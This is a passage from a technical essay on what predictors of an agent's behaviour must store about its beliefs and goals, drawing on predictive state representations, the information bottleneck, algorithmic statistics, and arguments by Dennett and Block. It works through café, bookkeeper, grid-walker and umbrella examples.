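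Suppose there is a fourth internal state, in which the customer picks tea because her doctor has forbidden coffee, and nothing she might observe would change her mind. Her row is then the same as that of a customer who likes tea, for every test. If the row for liking tea is weighted by 1, the row for the doctor's orders by −1 and the other rows by 0, the weighted sum of every column is zero. The predictive state therefore determines the total probability of the two tea states but not the probability of each. If the range of situations included a letter from the doctor lifting the ban, only the customer following doctor's orders would switch to coffee after reading it, so a test that began with the letter would distinguish the two states.

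If the record contains only her orders, the relative odds of the two tea states never change, so b can still be computed from the starting odds. If the record also shows her leaving the doctor's surgery with a leaflet about caffeine, and this does not change the forecast of her orders, the minimal sufficient statistic omits this clue, just as it omitted the smell of food that pointed to a worker's hunger.

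### Uncertainty and indecision

The two tea states have equal rows, so merging them would remove the dependence. Information about a mind can also disappear when every internal state has a different row. For example, one customer always picks tea, another always picks coffee, and a third is undecided. The undecided customer tosses a coin on her first visit and picks the same drink every time after that.

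For the undecided customer, "tea" has probability 1/2, "coffee" 1/2 and "tea, then tea" 1/2. She differs from a tea drinker, who would never start with coffee, and from a coffee drinker, but her row is exactly the average of theirs for tests of any length. Before her first order, no test can distinguish an undecided customer from one with a settled taste that the predictor does not know. If, according to the record, she has never tried either drink, she is more likely to be undecided, but the forecast may stay the same.

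Rosas and colleagues draw the same distinction for models of environments. Merging equivalent states removes duplicate rows but leaves any row that is a mixture of other rows. Knowing which internal states behave alike is therefore not enough to determine what information a predictor can discard. The predictor assigns probabilities to the internal states, and two quite different assignments can give the same predictions for everything the agent might do, even if no two of the states behave alike.

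A single feature of the mind can be written as a column with a 1 for each internal state that has the feature and a 0 for each that does not. The probability of the feature can be calculated from bU for every b exactly when this column is a weighted sum of the columns of U. The column for coin-tossing is 4 times the "tea" column minus 4 times the "tea, then tea" column, so the probability of coin-tossing can be calculated from bU, even if the undecided customer is added to the list. Once that customer is added, neither the column for indecision nor the column for an existing taste for tea is a weighted sum of the columns for any tests, so neither probability can be calculated from bU.

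### Beliefs that matter only later

A coin-tosser and an even mixture of habits give the same forecast for the next order, but a predictor must still distinguish them to forecast the next two orders. The same applies to beliefs. A customer who thinks the kitchen closes at three may order the same thing at noon as one who thinks it closes at five. A test that begins with the clock showing ten to three distinguishes them, because only the first customer then hurries to order a sandwich. Even if her belief has not affected her behaviour for years, it remains in the predictive state because some possible observation would make it do so.

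If the internal states and their workings are known, a search procedure from Littman and colleagues can establish that a belief is lost without trying ever longer tests. It begins with one-step tests and puts single steps in front of the tests it has found. It keeps a new test only if the test's column in U is not a weighted sum of the columns already kept. Once a full round adds no tests, longer tests cannot add any. With n internal states, the search keeps at most n tests, none longer than n steps. For the customer with three states, two steps are enough.

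A predictor that has only records of behaviour faces a harder task. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) divides it into finding core tests (the "discovery problem") and estimating the numbers that go with them (the "learning problem"). Thon and Jaeger note in *Links Between Multiplicity Automata, Observable Operator Models and Predictive State Representations* (2015) that a similar step-by-step search through estimated probabilities can fail to find a full set of core tests, even in simple systems. The predictor's numbers may then omit a belief that a perfect predictor would have kept.

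### Coordinates without labels

The café predictor stored the probabilities of "tea", "coffee" and "tea, then tea". It could equally have stored the first minus the second, the first plus the second, and seven times the third. The original numbers follow from the new ones, so the forecasts do not suffer. In general, let s be the row of stored numbers and m the column of weights for a test, so that the forecast is the product sm. Take any invertible matrix R, store sR in place of s, and use R⁻¹m in place of m. The forecast is then

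(sR)(R⁻¹m) = sm,

as before. A matching change in the update rule keeps all later forecasts the same. Thon and Jaeger prove the converse as well. If two models of this linear kind make the same forecasts and neither stores more numbers than necessary, an invertible matrix always turns one into the other.

The distribution b is one of these possible sets of coordinates whenever the rows of U are independent, but it predicts no better than the others. An investigator cannot tell from the stored numbers alone whether one of them is the probability that the agent is a coin-tosser, and a predictor may spread that probability over all of them. To identify it, the investigator needs U, and therefore a prior account of which internal states the agent might have and how each would act. The investigator also needs U to find b in a trained neural network, whose activity may contain b in some unknown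 mixture.

Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, developed a closely related formalism, on which Littman and colleagues built. An observable operator model assigns a matrix to each possible observation. After an observation, one multiplies the current state by the corresponding matrix and rescales the result. The state represents what is known about the future, and the matrices can contain negative numbers, unlike a table of transition probabilities between hidden states. Jaeger shows how to choose coordinates for the state so that each is the probability of some group of future events. These coordinates are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like a distribution over internal states, although they describe only future events.

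Negative numbers also make it possible to describe behaviour that no finite set of internal states can produce. In Jaeger's example, the "probability clock", one of two events happens at each step. Suppose a worker either works or takes a break, and every break returns her to the same starting point. The probability that she works next starts at 0.55, falls to about 0.31 after two periods of work, climbs to about 0.79 after five and then falls again, in a wave that takes a little over six steps and never repeats exactly. Three numbers are enough to calculate these probabilities exactly, because each period of work rotates the state by a fixed angle. Jaeger proves that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce them exactly, and estimates that a reasonable approximation would need at least six.

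## The information bottleneck and the order in which detail is lost

A perfect predictor can need a lot of memory. For example, a perfect predictor of the office worker needs infinitely many states. A predictor with less memory forecasts less accurately, and it needs a rule for choosing which distinctions to drop.

### Trading storage for prediction

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed such a rule. One of their examples is speech, where a transcript takes up far less space than a recording but preserves the words. For an agent with history H and future actions F, the method chooses the summary T that minimises

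I(H;T) − β × I(T;F).

I(H;T) is the amount of information that T stores about the history, and I(T;F) is the amount it provides about the agent's future actions. The positive number β sets the trade-off between them. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) describes the method as giving up 1/β bits of prediction to save one bit of storage. If β is 100, storing another bit is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.01 bits of prediction. Some researchers, including those who built the bottlenecked recurrent networks discussed in a later section, multiply the storage term instead, so a larger multiplier in their work means less storage.

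T may depend partly on chance. Write p(t|h) for the probability that history h receives summary t, and p(t) for how often t occurs overall. Tishby and colleagues prove that the best assignment satisfies

p(t|h) = p(t) × 2^(−β × D(h,t)) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities for each history add up to 1. D(h,t) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in bits, between the forecast from the history and the forecast from the summary:

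D(h,t) = Σ P(f|h) × log₂ [P(f|h) / P(f|t)].

The divergence is zero if the two forecasts are identical. It grows as the summary gives lower probabilities to actions that the history makes likely, and it is infinite if the summary gives zero probability to an action that could follow the history. Suppose two summaries are equally common, and their divergences from a history's forecast are 0.01 and 0.11 bits. The odds that the history receives the closer summary are 2 to 1 when β is 10 and 1,024 to 1 when β is 100. Histories therefore merge when their forecasts are close, and β determines how close they must be.

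The equation is circular, because each summary's forecast is the average forecast of the histories assigned to it. In practice, one starts with a guess and updates the assignments, the frequencies of the summaries and their forecasts in turn until they converge. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, caution that this procedure may find only a local optimum.

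Tishby and colleagues derive the Kullback-Leibler divergence from their objective rather than choosing it as their measure of error. Averaged over histories and summaries, the divergence equals I(H;F|T), the information about future actions that the summary loses, as Wang and Dai also show.

Distinguishing the optimist from the pessimist in the two-option learner example can improve prediction very little. When the unchosen value faded by 25%, their probabilities of choosing left after a rewarded choice differed by less than one percentage point. If both learners are equally likely, a predictor that merges them loses about 0.00007 bits of information about the next choice. β would have to be about 10,000 to keep them apart for that choice alone.

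### From no detail to all of it

A summary cannot provide more information about the future than it stores about the past, so a blank summary is optimal when β is 1 or less. As β grows without limit, the bottleneck's optimal summaries approach the minimal sufficient statistics. Shamir and colleagues prove that these are exactly the summaries that store the least among those that predict as well as possible.

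*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proves the same for sequences of events, where the minimal sufficient statistic is the class of histories with the same forecast. One of its test processes matches a worker who never takes two breaks in a row and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take one. Three steps of her record have an entropy of about 2.25 bits. With a large β, the method stores about 0.92 bits, enough to tell whether she has just taken a break, and predicts as well as the whole record.

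Even a tiny penalty on storage matters. Without one, Still and colleagues point out, every sufficient summary scores equally well, including the complete record. A later section discusses whether ordinary training of neural networks imposes any such penalty.

At intermediate values of β, the method merges histories that lead to different behaviour. Still and colleagues studied a process that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. An agent that acted this way would have four classes, one for each point in the cycle, and tracking them would take two bits. The best two-state summary merges the point where the agent is about to do 0, 0 with the point where it is about to do 1, 1. The predictor then gives each pair of actions a probability of one half, although the agent's next two actions are certain.

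Another example is a process that repeats a three-symbol pattern. The first two symbols are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. With records of three steps and forecasts of two, this process has eight classes. The best four-state summary mixes the classes in pairs. It stores a third as much as the full set and keeps half of the predictive information.

Limited data is a further reason to merge classes, because random variation in a short record can look like a difference in behaviour. Still and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the sampling error from the information that a summary seems to provide. With 100 observations of two possible events and forecasts two steps ahead, an additional class is worth having only if it adds at least about 0.023 bits.

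### A goal and a habit

A hypothetical bookkeeper processes payments one at a time. She is equally likely to have the goal of serving her employer or of stealing from it. A colleague checks 99% of the payments, and for those both goals lead to the same action. Nobody checks the other 1%, which she records if she is loyal and diverts if she is a thief.

She also has a habit that affects whether she fills in the date or the amount first on each form. With one version of the habit she starts with the date 60% of the time, and with the other, 40% of the time. The two versions are equally likely and independent of her goal. Suppose we already know from the record both her goal and which version of the habit she has, so the only question is what to store.

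Knowing her goal gives one bit of information about the next payment in the 1% of cases that nobody checks and none in the rest, an average of 0.01 bits. Knowing her habit slightly improves the forecast for every form. It reduces the entropy of the order of the entries from 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss, to 0.971 bits, a gain of about 0.029 bits. A predictor that can store only one bit should therefore store which box she tends to fill in first rather than whether she is a thief.

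The same order appears as β rises. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, give a condition for the method to store anything at all. Take a group G of histories with total probability P(G). Storing something is worthwhile if β exceeds

(1/P(G) − 1) / (R − 1),

where R is the average of P(f|G)/P(f) over the futures that follow G. For the histories of a thief, P(G) is 1/2, so the numerator is 1. The ratio P(f|G)/P(f) is 1 for checked payments and 2 for unchecked ones, so R is 1.01 and the threshold is 100. For the histories with the date-first habit, R is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the threshold is 25.

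In this example, the habit enters the best summary at exactly β = 25 and the goal at exactly β = 100. Below 25 the summary is blank. Between 25 and 100 it contains information about the habit alone, and only a little at first. It gives the right version of the habit about 83% of the time at β = 30 and about 98% of the time at β = 50. The goal enters all at once because each bit stored about it always yields exactly 0.01 bits of relevant information. *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026) gives a short proof of the general rule: if a signal arrives intact with some probability and otherwise not at all, the information that gets through is that probability times the original information.

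The habit is a standard noisy channel that sometimes flips a bit, and the goal is one that sometimes erases it. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) shows how to compare any channel with one that erases. By that comparison, a 60/40 habit never provides more information than a habit that is fully visible in 4% of payments and invisible in the rest, while the goal is fully visible in only 1%.

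Wu and colleagues concluded that a group of histories enters early if it is common, allows confident forecasts, and leads to futures that are otherwise unusual. They also showed a threshold in practice when they trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20% of the labels flipped. The networks did no better than guessing when β was below 3.25.

*Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) extends this analysis to the features that enter later. At each new threshold, the summary gains the missing feature of the input that correlates most strongly with the target. The threshold is 1 divided by the square of that correlation. The bookkeeper's habit has a correlation of 0.2 with her next action and her goal has a correlation of 0.1, so the thresholds are again 25 and 100. When Wu and Fischer trained networks to sort small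 photographs into ten categories, using some incorrect labels, accuracy rose in jumps as they increased β.

The order thus depends on how often a mental variable affects behaviour and by how much, not on its importance to the person's character or to her own account of herself. If 5% of the payments went unchecked, the goal would provide 0.05 bits of information about behaviour and would enter before the habit. The threshold does not depend on how rare the goal is. If only one bookkeeper in a hundred were a thief, storing the goal would take about 0.08 bits and provide about 0.0008 bits of such information, and the goal would still enter at a β of 100.

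### A longer horizon

A predictor forecasting the next 100 payments gains much more from knowing the goal. The probability that at least one of them goes unchecked is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, and a single unchecked payment reveals the goal. Knowing the goal therefore gives the predictor about 0.63 bits of information about those payments.

The habit's value also rises from 0.029 bits, but by less than a factor of 100, because the forms increasingly repeat the same evidence. The number of forms that start with the date averages 60 under one version of the habit and 40 under the other, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the two ranges of counts overlap little. Averaging the remaining uncertainty over all possible counts gives the habit a value of about 0.92 bits.

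| | Goal | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Worth for the next payment | 0.010 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Enters the summary at a β of | 100 | 25 |
| Worth for the next 100 payments | 0.63 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Enters the summary at a β of | 1.6 | 1.1 |

With β at 10, a predictor stores neither the goal nor the habit to forecast one payment, but stores both to forecast 100. A longer horizon can therefore make the goal worth storing, but in this example the goal is never more informative than the habit. Over n payments, the information the goal gives about them falls short of one bit by 0.99^n, while the habit's falls short by less than 0.98^n. A predictor with room for only one bit should store the habit at every horizon.

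### Weighting by stakes

The bookkeeper's employer would probably care more about theft than about the order of the boxes, but the bottleneck gives equal weight to a bit of information about either. To weight them differently, one can use rate-distortion theory, the older theory of compression on which Tishby and colleagues built their method. It lets the user choose the measure of error. One then minimises I(H;T) plus β times the average error, and the best assignment has the same form as before, with the chosen error in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

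Suppose an auditor counts a forecasting error about an unchecked payment 20 times as heavily as an error about the order of the boxes. Each bit stored about the goal then yields 0.2 weighted bits per payment, so the goal enters at a β of 5, well before the habit, which enters at 25. The goal would enter first at any weight above 4.

The auditor has to weight errors by the question, not by the answer. If errors counted more heavily when she steals than when she does not, the predictor could improve its score by exaggerating the probability of theft. A loss is called proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. Wang and Dai show that different proper losses can penalize confusing the same two classes by different amounts. As long as every difference between forecasts is still penalized, the stakes change the order in which a predictor loses distinctions, but perfect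 prediction requires the same classes as before.

Tishby and colleagues thought the main weakness of rate-distortion theory was that it requires choosing a measure of error, which determines which features count as relevant. Their method requires choosing a target instead. In the bookkeeper's case, choosing her future actions as the target and counting every bit equally already favours the habit.

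### When the history determines the action

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that if the target is a deterministic function of the input, varying β doesn't produce a series of summaries with gradually more detail. The courier's turn determines which door she will ring at, so each bit stored about the door adds exactly one bit of prediction, until the door is fully predicted. The best summary is therefore blank when β is below 1 and gives the door with certainty when β is even slightly above 1. The bookkeeper's goal similarly enters the summary all at once, because it fully determines what she does with an unchecked payment.

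The information bottleneck allows intermediate summaries, but it doesn't favour sensible ones over ones that forget at random. For the agent that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1, the summary with two states stores one bit and provides one bit about the next two actions. A summary that gives the exact point in the cycle half the time, and is otherwise blank, also stores and provides one bit. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that such random forgetting is always among the optimal solutions in the deterministic case.

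They also tried to obtain intermediate summaries of handwritten digits by penalising the square of the stored information, a method that can reach every level of detail. One network put the ones in one group, the sevens in another, and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same settings produced different groups. The digits are about equally common, so any division into groups of eight, one and one scores about the same, whether or not the digits in a group look alike.

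The problem remains in a milder form when the input nearly determines the target. It therefore affects predictors of any agent whose past observations and actions almost always determine what it does next. The groups that a compressed predictor forms for such an agent may be accidents of training.

### Whether compression favours beliefs and goals

People predict one another by talking about beliefs and goals, which takes far fewer words than describing brains. This suggests, but does not prove, that a predictor forced to compress must also arrive at beliefs and goals. Shalizi and Crutchfield recount in *Computational Mechanics* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasised the trade-off between a predictor's simplicity and its accuracy. They find it plausible that higher-level phenomena are patterns that simplify a great deal while losing little accuracy. If goals are patterns of this kind,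 compression through an information bottleneck should recover them.

The bookkeeper is a counterexample to the general inference, since a tight bottleneck stores her habit and drops her goal. But if a goal explains a lot of behaviour, compression favours storing something equivalent to it, and to that extent the inference is sound. If her goal affected her actions in fifty kinds of situation, a table of what she does in each would have fifty entries, all determined by one bit, and a compressed predictor would store that bit once.

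A predictor can store something equivalent to a goal without representing it as a goal. Shamir and colleagues note that the possible values of T are arbitrary and that only their probabilistic relations to the input and the target matter. A predictor with two bits to spare could store whether the bookkeeper is a thief and whether she tends to start with the date. It could instead store whether exactly one of these is true, along with whether she tends to start with the date. As with the café predictor's numbers, each pair can be calculated from the other, so both get the same score under the objective, although only the first pair has a separate entry for her goal.

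If greed and a blackmailer's orders would lead the bookkeeper to do the same things in every situation under consideration, they share one entry, like the café customer's two reasons for ordering tea. The single bit behind the fifty situations therefore doesn't have to stand for a desire to steal.

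## Where a predictor stores a goal that never changes

The bookkeeper's goal was worth storing because she could have been either loyal or a thief. Now suppose someone builds a predictor for one bookkeeper who is a thief and always will be. The predictor needs nothing from her record to forecast correctly that she will divert every unchecked payment, because her goal is built into the fixed procedure that produces the forecasts.

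### The statistic and the rule

Besides the statistic T, which changes with the history, a predictor needs a fixed rule that turns T into probabilities. In a trained neural network, T is the activity that a particular history produces. The rule is part of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed.

Entropy and mutual information measure variation, so if an agent's goal G has only one possible value, its entropy Ent(G) is zero. No variable can provide more information about G than Ent(G), so I(G;H), I(G;T) and I(G;H|T) are also zero. The goal then counts as retained, but only trivially, because the history had no information about it to lose. This is true however much the goal matters. For example, the goal of a bookkeeper who stole every payment would also have zero entropy.

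A probe cannot find such a goal either. Researchers train a probe on cases where the value it should detect varies. If every case has the same goal, a probe can always be right by giving the same answer, without using any information from the network's internal states. To find the goal, researchers would have to examine the weights or compare networks trained on agents with different goals.

### One walker or many

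An agent on a 10-by-10 grid always walks to the same goal square by a shortest path. It first moves along its row to the goal's column, then along that column to the goal. When it arrives, it starts a new walk from a random square.

A predictor built for this one walker needs to store only the walker's current square, because the rule and that square determine the rest of the route. The statistic therefore does not include the goal.

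The predictor is now given an unknown walker, whose goal is equally likely to be any of the 100 squares. The walker starts in column 3, row 5, and steps right, so its goal must be in columns 4 to 10, which leaves 70 squares. In column 7 it turns up, which leaves the five squares above it. The square where it stops is its goal, and the predictor has to store that goal along with the walker's current square, because the next walk will lead to the same place. The walker may be the same one as before, since only the range of agents that the predictor has to predict has changed.

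The statistic omits a walker's reason for going to its square if the reason never affects its route, as with the café customer's two reasons for ordering tea. A habit that all the walkers share, such as moving along the row first, is part of the rule rather than the statistic. If half of them moved along the column first, the predictor would also have to infer each walker's habit. Similarly, a network trained on chess games by players of many strengths may have to infer a player's strength.

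### The length of the rule

Sufficiency does not restrict the form of the rule. A rule for a walker could be a table that gives a move for each of the 100 squares. There are four moves, so each entry takes two bits and the table takes 200 bits. The rule could also consist of the goal square, which takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a program for walking to any given square. Both rules use the same statistic and give the same forecasts.

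For 100 walkers, the tables take 20,000 bits. The goals take about 660 bits, plus the program, which all the walkers share. If the program takes 1,000 bits, the goals and program together are shorter than the tables when there are six or more walkers. A larger grid has a similar effect, even for a single walker. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, its table takes 20,000 bits and its goal only about 13. A goal therefore shortens the rule when it accounts for behaviour in many situations or by many agents.

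The goal-based rule also predicts moves from squares where nobody has seen the walker. A walk from column 3, row 5 to a goal in column 7, row 8 fills in only seven entries of a table of moves, but after that walk the rule gives the walker's move from every square.

Such forecasts can fail if the environment changes in a way that makes the agent's behaviour depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behaviour in one environment only partly determines what it will do in another, even if its goal is known. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work. It then meets patients who are taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of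 the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, the rates are 80% and 40%. An onlooker who doesn't know which model the AI has learned cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Real agents also make mistakes, and a description has to account for them. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an idealised form of the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model that minimises the combined length of the model and the data given the model. Suppose a walker makes a wrong move 10% of the time, with the three wrong moves equally likely. A plain list of 1,000 moves takes 2,000 bits. Someone who has the goal and the program can encode the same moves in about 630 bits, most of which encode the mistakes.

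### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that savings of this kind make beliefs and desires real. He starts with pictures made of 900 black and white dots, each of which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If a picture shows five black bars and a few stray dots, it takes fewer bits to describe the bars and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if the data have a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can find it. In his noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that it cancels the saving, although the same program printed the bars.

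Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, you could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. Predicting it cell by cell would mean tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An onlooker who recognises it as a chess player can instead predict it by working out white's best move. Likewise, you can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but trying to predict it by tracing light to his eyes and signals through his nerves would be hopeless. Dennett concludes that beliefs are real in roughly the way that centres of gravity are. The walker's goal also passes Dennett's test, since it shortens the description of the walker's moves.

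The test does not require the goal to be written down anywhere inside the walker. Dennett attributes a stricter view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are real only if the pattern also appears as structures in the brain. Dennett responds with a second set of pictures that show much the same bars. A program made them from blurred bands of dots by repeatedly picking a small window at random and giving all its dots the majority colour. These small steps produced the sharp edges without starting from a clean set of bars. A short description that mentions a goal therefore shows that there is a pattern in the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent produces it.

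Dennett accepts that two such descriptions can compete. Two people may attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman and bet on what she will do. They make different wrong predictions, and each treats the errors as noise. If both do well in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. Millhouse (2021) wants a more strongly realist criterion. He asks how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern, and argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the pattern is well instantiated.

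### Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that holds a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

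A predictor of Aunt Bertha could work in the same way, by storing her answer at every point in every possible conversation. Its forecasts would be perfect, and none of its entries would stand for anything she wants or believes. Perfect prediction therefore does not require a rule with a goal in it, as the walker's 200-bit table also shows on a small scale. In practice, there are too many conversations to store. A rough estimate that Block discusses puts the number at 10^1500, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, which is fair for an argument about what intelligence is, but a predictor that someone has to build needs a shorter rule.

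The agent could be a lookup machine too. The goal-based rule predicts a walker that follows a stored table to column 7, row 8 as well as it predicts one that plans its route on a map. The short description would still be evidence of where the table came from. There are about 10^60 possible tables, and at most 400 of them produce this kind of walk to a single square. Such a table is very unlikely to arise by chance, so a designer or a learning process probably selected it for reaching the goal.

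### Whether the rule has to deliberate

Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence requires producing sensible answers without an exponential explosion of search, which would exclude the lookup machine. Block answers that this concedes his main point, that intelligence depends on inner processing. He also describes a robot that would pass the amended test. Its computer contains a description of your psychological mechanisms, deduces from it what you would do, and makes the robot do that. If someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, it says "Heraclitus" because the computer has deduced that you would. Block finds it far from obvious that the robot thinks your thoughts, though he admits he has only sketched the argument.

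Block's robot predicts with a compact rule, which may well include your goals. The problem the agent solves determines whether a predictor with such a rule must also reproduce the agent's deliberation. For example, a walker might compare every route across the open grid before choosing one, but its predictor only has to compare the current column with the goal's column and then the current row with the goal's row.

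Walls between the squares make this harder. There are 180 pairs of neighbouring squares, so a map of the walls takes 180 bits, and the same map serves all the walkers. Comparing columns and rows no longer gives the right move, so the predictor has to search the map for a route or store the results of earlier searches. It need not search the way the walker does, since the walker might explore forwards from where it stands while the predictor works backwards from the goal. Similarly, Dennett's onlooker avoids an enormous amount of calculation about cells but still has to find a good chess move.

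Description length does not measure running time. The shortest rule may be slow because it repeats the agent's reasoning step by step, so a predictor with plenty of memory but little time may do better with a long lookup table.

### Algorithmic sufficient statistics

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, develop a general theory of such descriptions from a proposal that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov made in the 1970s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. One can also describe x in two parts, with a program that lists a set S of records including x, and then the position of x in the list. The total length is

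K(S) + log₂ |S|,

where |S| is the number of records in S. Apart from a fixed constant, this is never less than K(x). If it equals K(x) up to such a constant, the shortest program for S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. It is minimal if no other set that achieves this has a shorter program.

Suppose a sequence x of 1,000 coin tosses includes 250 heads, and let S be the set of all sequences of that length with 250 heads. Describing x takes about 10 bits for the number of heads and about 806 for its position in a list of S, well short of 1,000 bits in total. Most sequences in S have no much shorter description, so the number of heads is again enough to specify the statistic. The set that contains only x is also sufficient, like the complete record in ordinary statistics, but its program has to include every detail of x. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives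 a counterpart to Lehmann and Scheffé's condition, in which a short program can compute a minimal statistic from any other sufficient one.

For the hundred walkers, let x be all their tables, and let S contain every record in which each walker heads for a single square. There are 100^100 such records, so specifying the position of x in S takes about 660 bits, and the program for S is the one that the walkers share. If the goals are random, no description of x is much shorter than this program and position together, so S is sufficient. The goals are encoded in the position, not in the program for S. Despite its name, an algorithmic sufficient statistic of this record resembles a predictor's rule more than the statistic that the predictor computes from a history.

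In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the first part of such a description meaningful information and the second part accidental. In a record of the planets, the laws of gravity are meaningful and the settings of the particular observations are accidental. By the same standard, the walkers' goals are accidental, although they are all that distinguishes one walker from another.

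Vereshchagin and Vitányi also connect description length with prediction. They consider the best predictor whose program stays within a given length, and define its loss as the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each event that occurred. Up to small terms, this loss equals log₂ of the size of the smallest set that contains the record and that a program of that length can list. The loss can fall gradually or suddenly as the length limit rises. For some records, a slight increase in program length takes the best predictor from little better than guessing to almost no errors.

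A set can also score well without dividing the record in a natural way. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a record that begins with some string and continues at random. The natural set contains every record that begins with that string, but an artificial set, built from a list of all sufficiently simple records, can be just as small and have just as short a program. A short description of an agent's behaviour therefore need not contain anything people would recognise as a goal, let alone the agent's true goal.

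The complexity K(x) also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for walking to a square, the goal-based rule is shorter even for a single walker. But translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so it cannot cancel a saving that keeps growing with the number of walkers.

No program can compute K(x) for every record. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first record with a complexity of more than a million bits. That record would then have a description much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can still run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest two-part description found so far. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that the best description eventually stops changing, but that we can never be certain it has. Someone who has found the goal-based rule for the hundred walkers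 knows that about 660 bits and the program are enough, but has no general way to prove that no shorter rule exists.

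## Goals and beliefs that no behaviour can tell apart

Dennett's two observers attributed different beliefs and desires to the same woman, and their predictions of what she would do sometimes differed. Two such accounts can also agree on every prediction. Watching her for longer would then favour neither, and either could be used to predict her behaviour perfectly. The easiest way to construct such a pair is to offset a difference in how probable she thinks an outcome is with a difference in how bad she considers it.

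### Probability against cost

Agents A and B decide each morning whether to take an umbrella, and each picks the option with the lower expected unpleasantness. They disagree about the chance of rain and about how unpleasant each outcome is.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of getting wet | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of carrying the umbrella in rain | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of carrying it in dry weather | 2 | 3.5 |
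| Expected cost without the umbrella | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost with the umbrella | 2 | 2 |

Both take the umbrella. Then a dark cloud appears, of a kind four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, A's probability of rain rises to 0.63 and B's to 0.86. A now expects to lose 6.32 without the umbrella and 2 with it, while B expects to lose 4.29 without it and 1.36 with it, so both take it again.

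The two agents will agree on whether to carry the umbrella whatever the evidence, because their expected costs are sums of the same products of probability and cost: 3 for getting wet, 0.6 for carrying the umbrella in rain and 1.4 for carrying it in dry weather. The cloud multiplies both rain products by 4, so the totals become 12 without the umbrella and 2.4 + 1.4 = 3.8 with it. Each agent then divides both totals by the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1, which is 1.9 for A and 2.8 for B. This doesn't change which total is lower. Each agent leaves the umbrella at home only when the evidence favours dry weather by more than 12 to 7.

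B therefore considers rain twice as likely as A does and cares half as much about every outcome when it rains. B considers dry weather less likely than A does and cares 1.75 times as much about every outcome when it is dry. The same rescaling works for any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1, so this one behavioural class contains infinitely many combinations of belief and desire. Predicting umbrella decisions requires only the ratio of 12 to 7.

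The record of choices gives no information about which of the two an agent is, so the minimal statistic has none to drop. The uncertainty is part of Ent(M|H). If the record also mentions a childhood in a rainy town, which makes B's beliefs more likely, the minimal statistic drops that clue, as it dropped the café customer's leaflet.

Suppose instead that B, like A, loses 2 by carrying the umbrella, whatever the weather. Before any evidence, B still expects to lose 3 without the umbrella and 2 with it. But if the morning's evidence favours dry weather by two to one, A's probability of rain falls to 0.18 and B's to 0.43. A now expects to lose 1.76 without the umbrella and leaves it at home, while B expects to lose 2.14 without it and takes it.

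The new requirement separated the agents because B's losses could no longer vary with the weather to make up for its different probabilities. The requirement doesn't always separate them. If B's loss from getting wet were about 4.29 instead of 5, B would again switch at exactly 12 to 7, and only a different kind of choice, such as a bet that pays one unit if it rains, would reveal its belief. If a unit is worth the same in all weather, A will pay up to 0.3 for the bet and this version of B up to 0.6.

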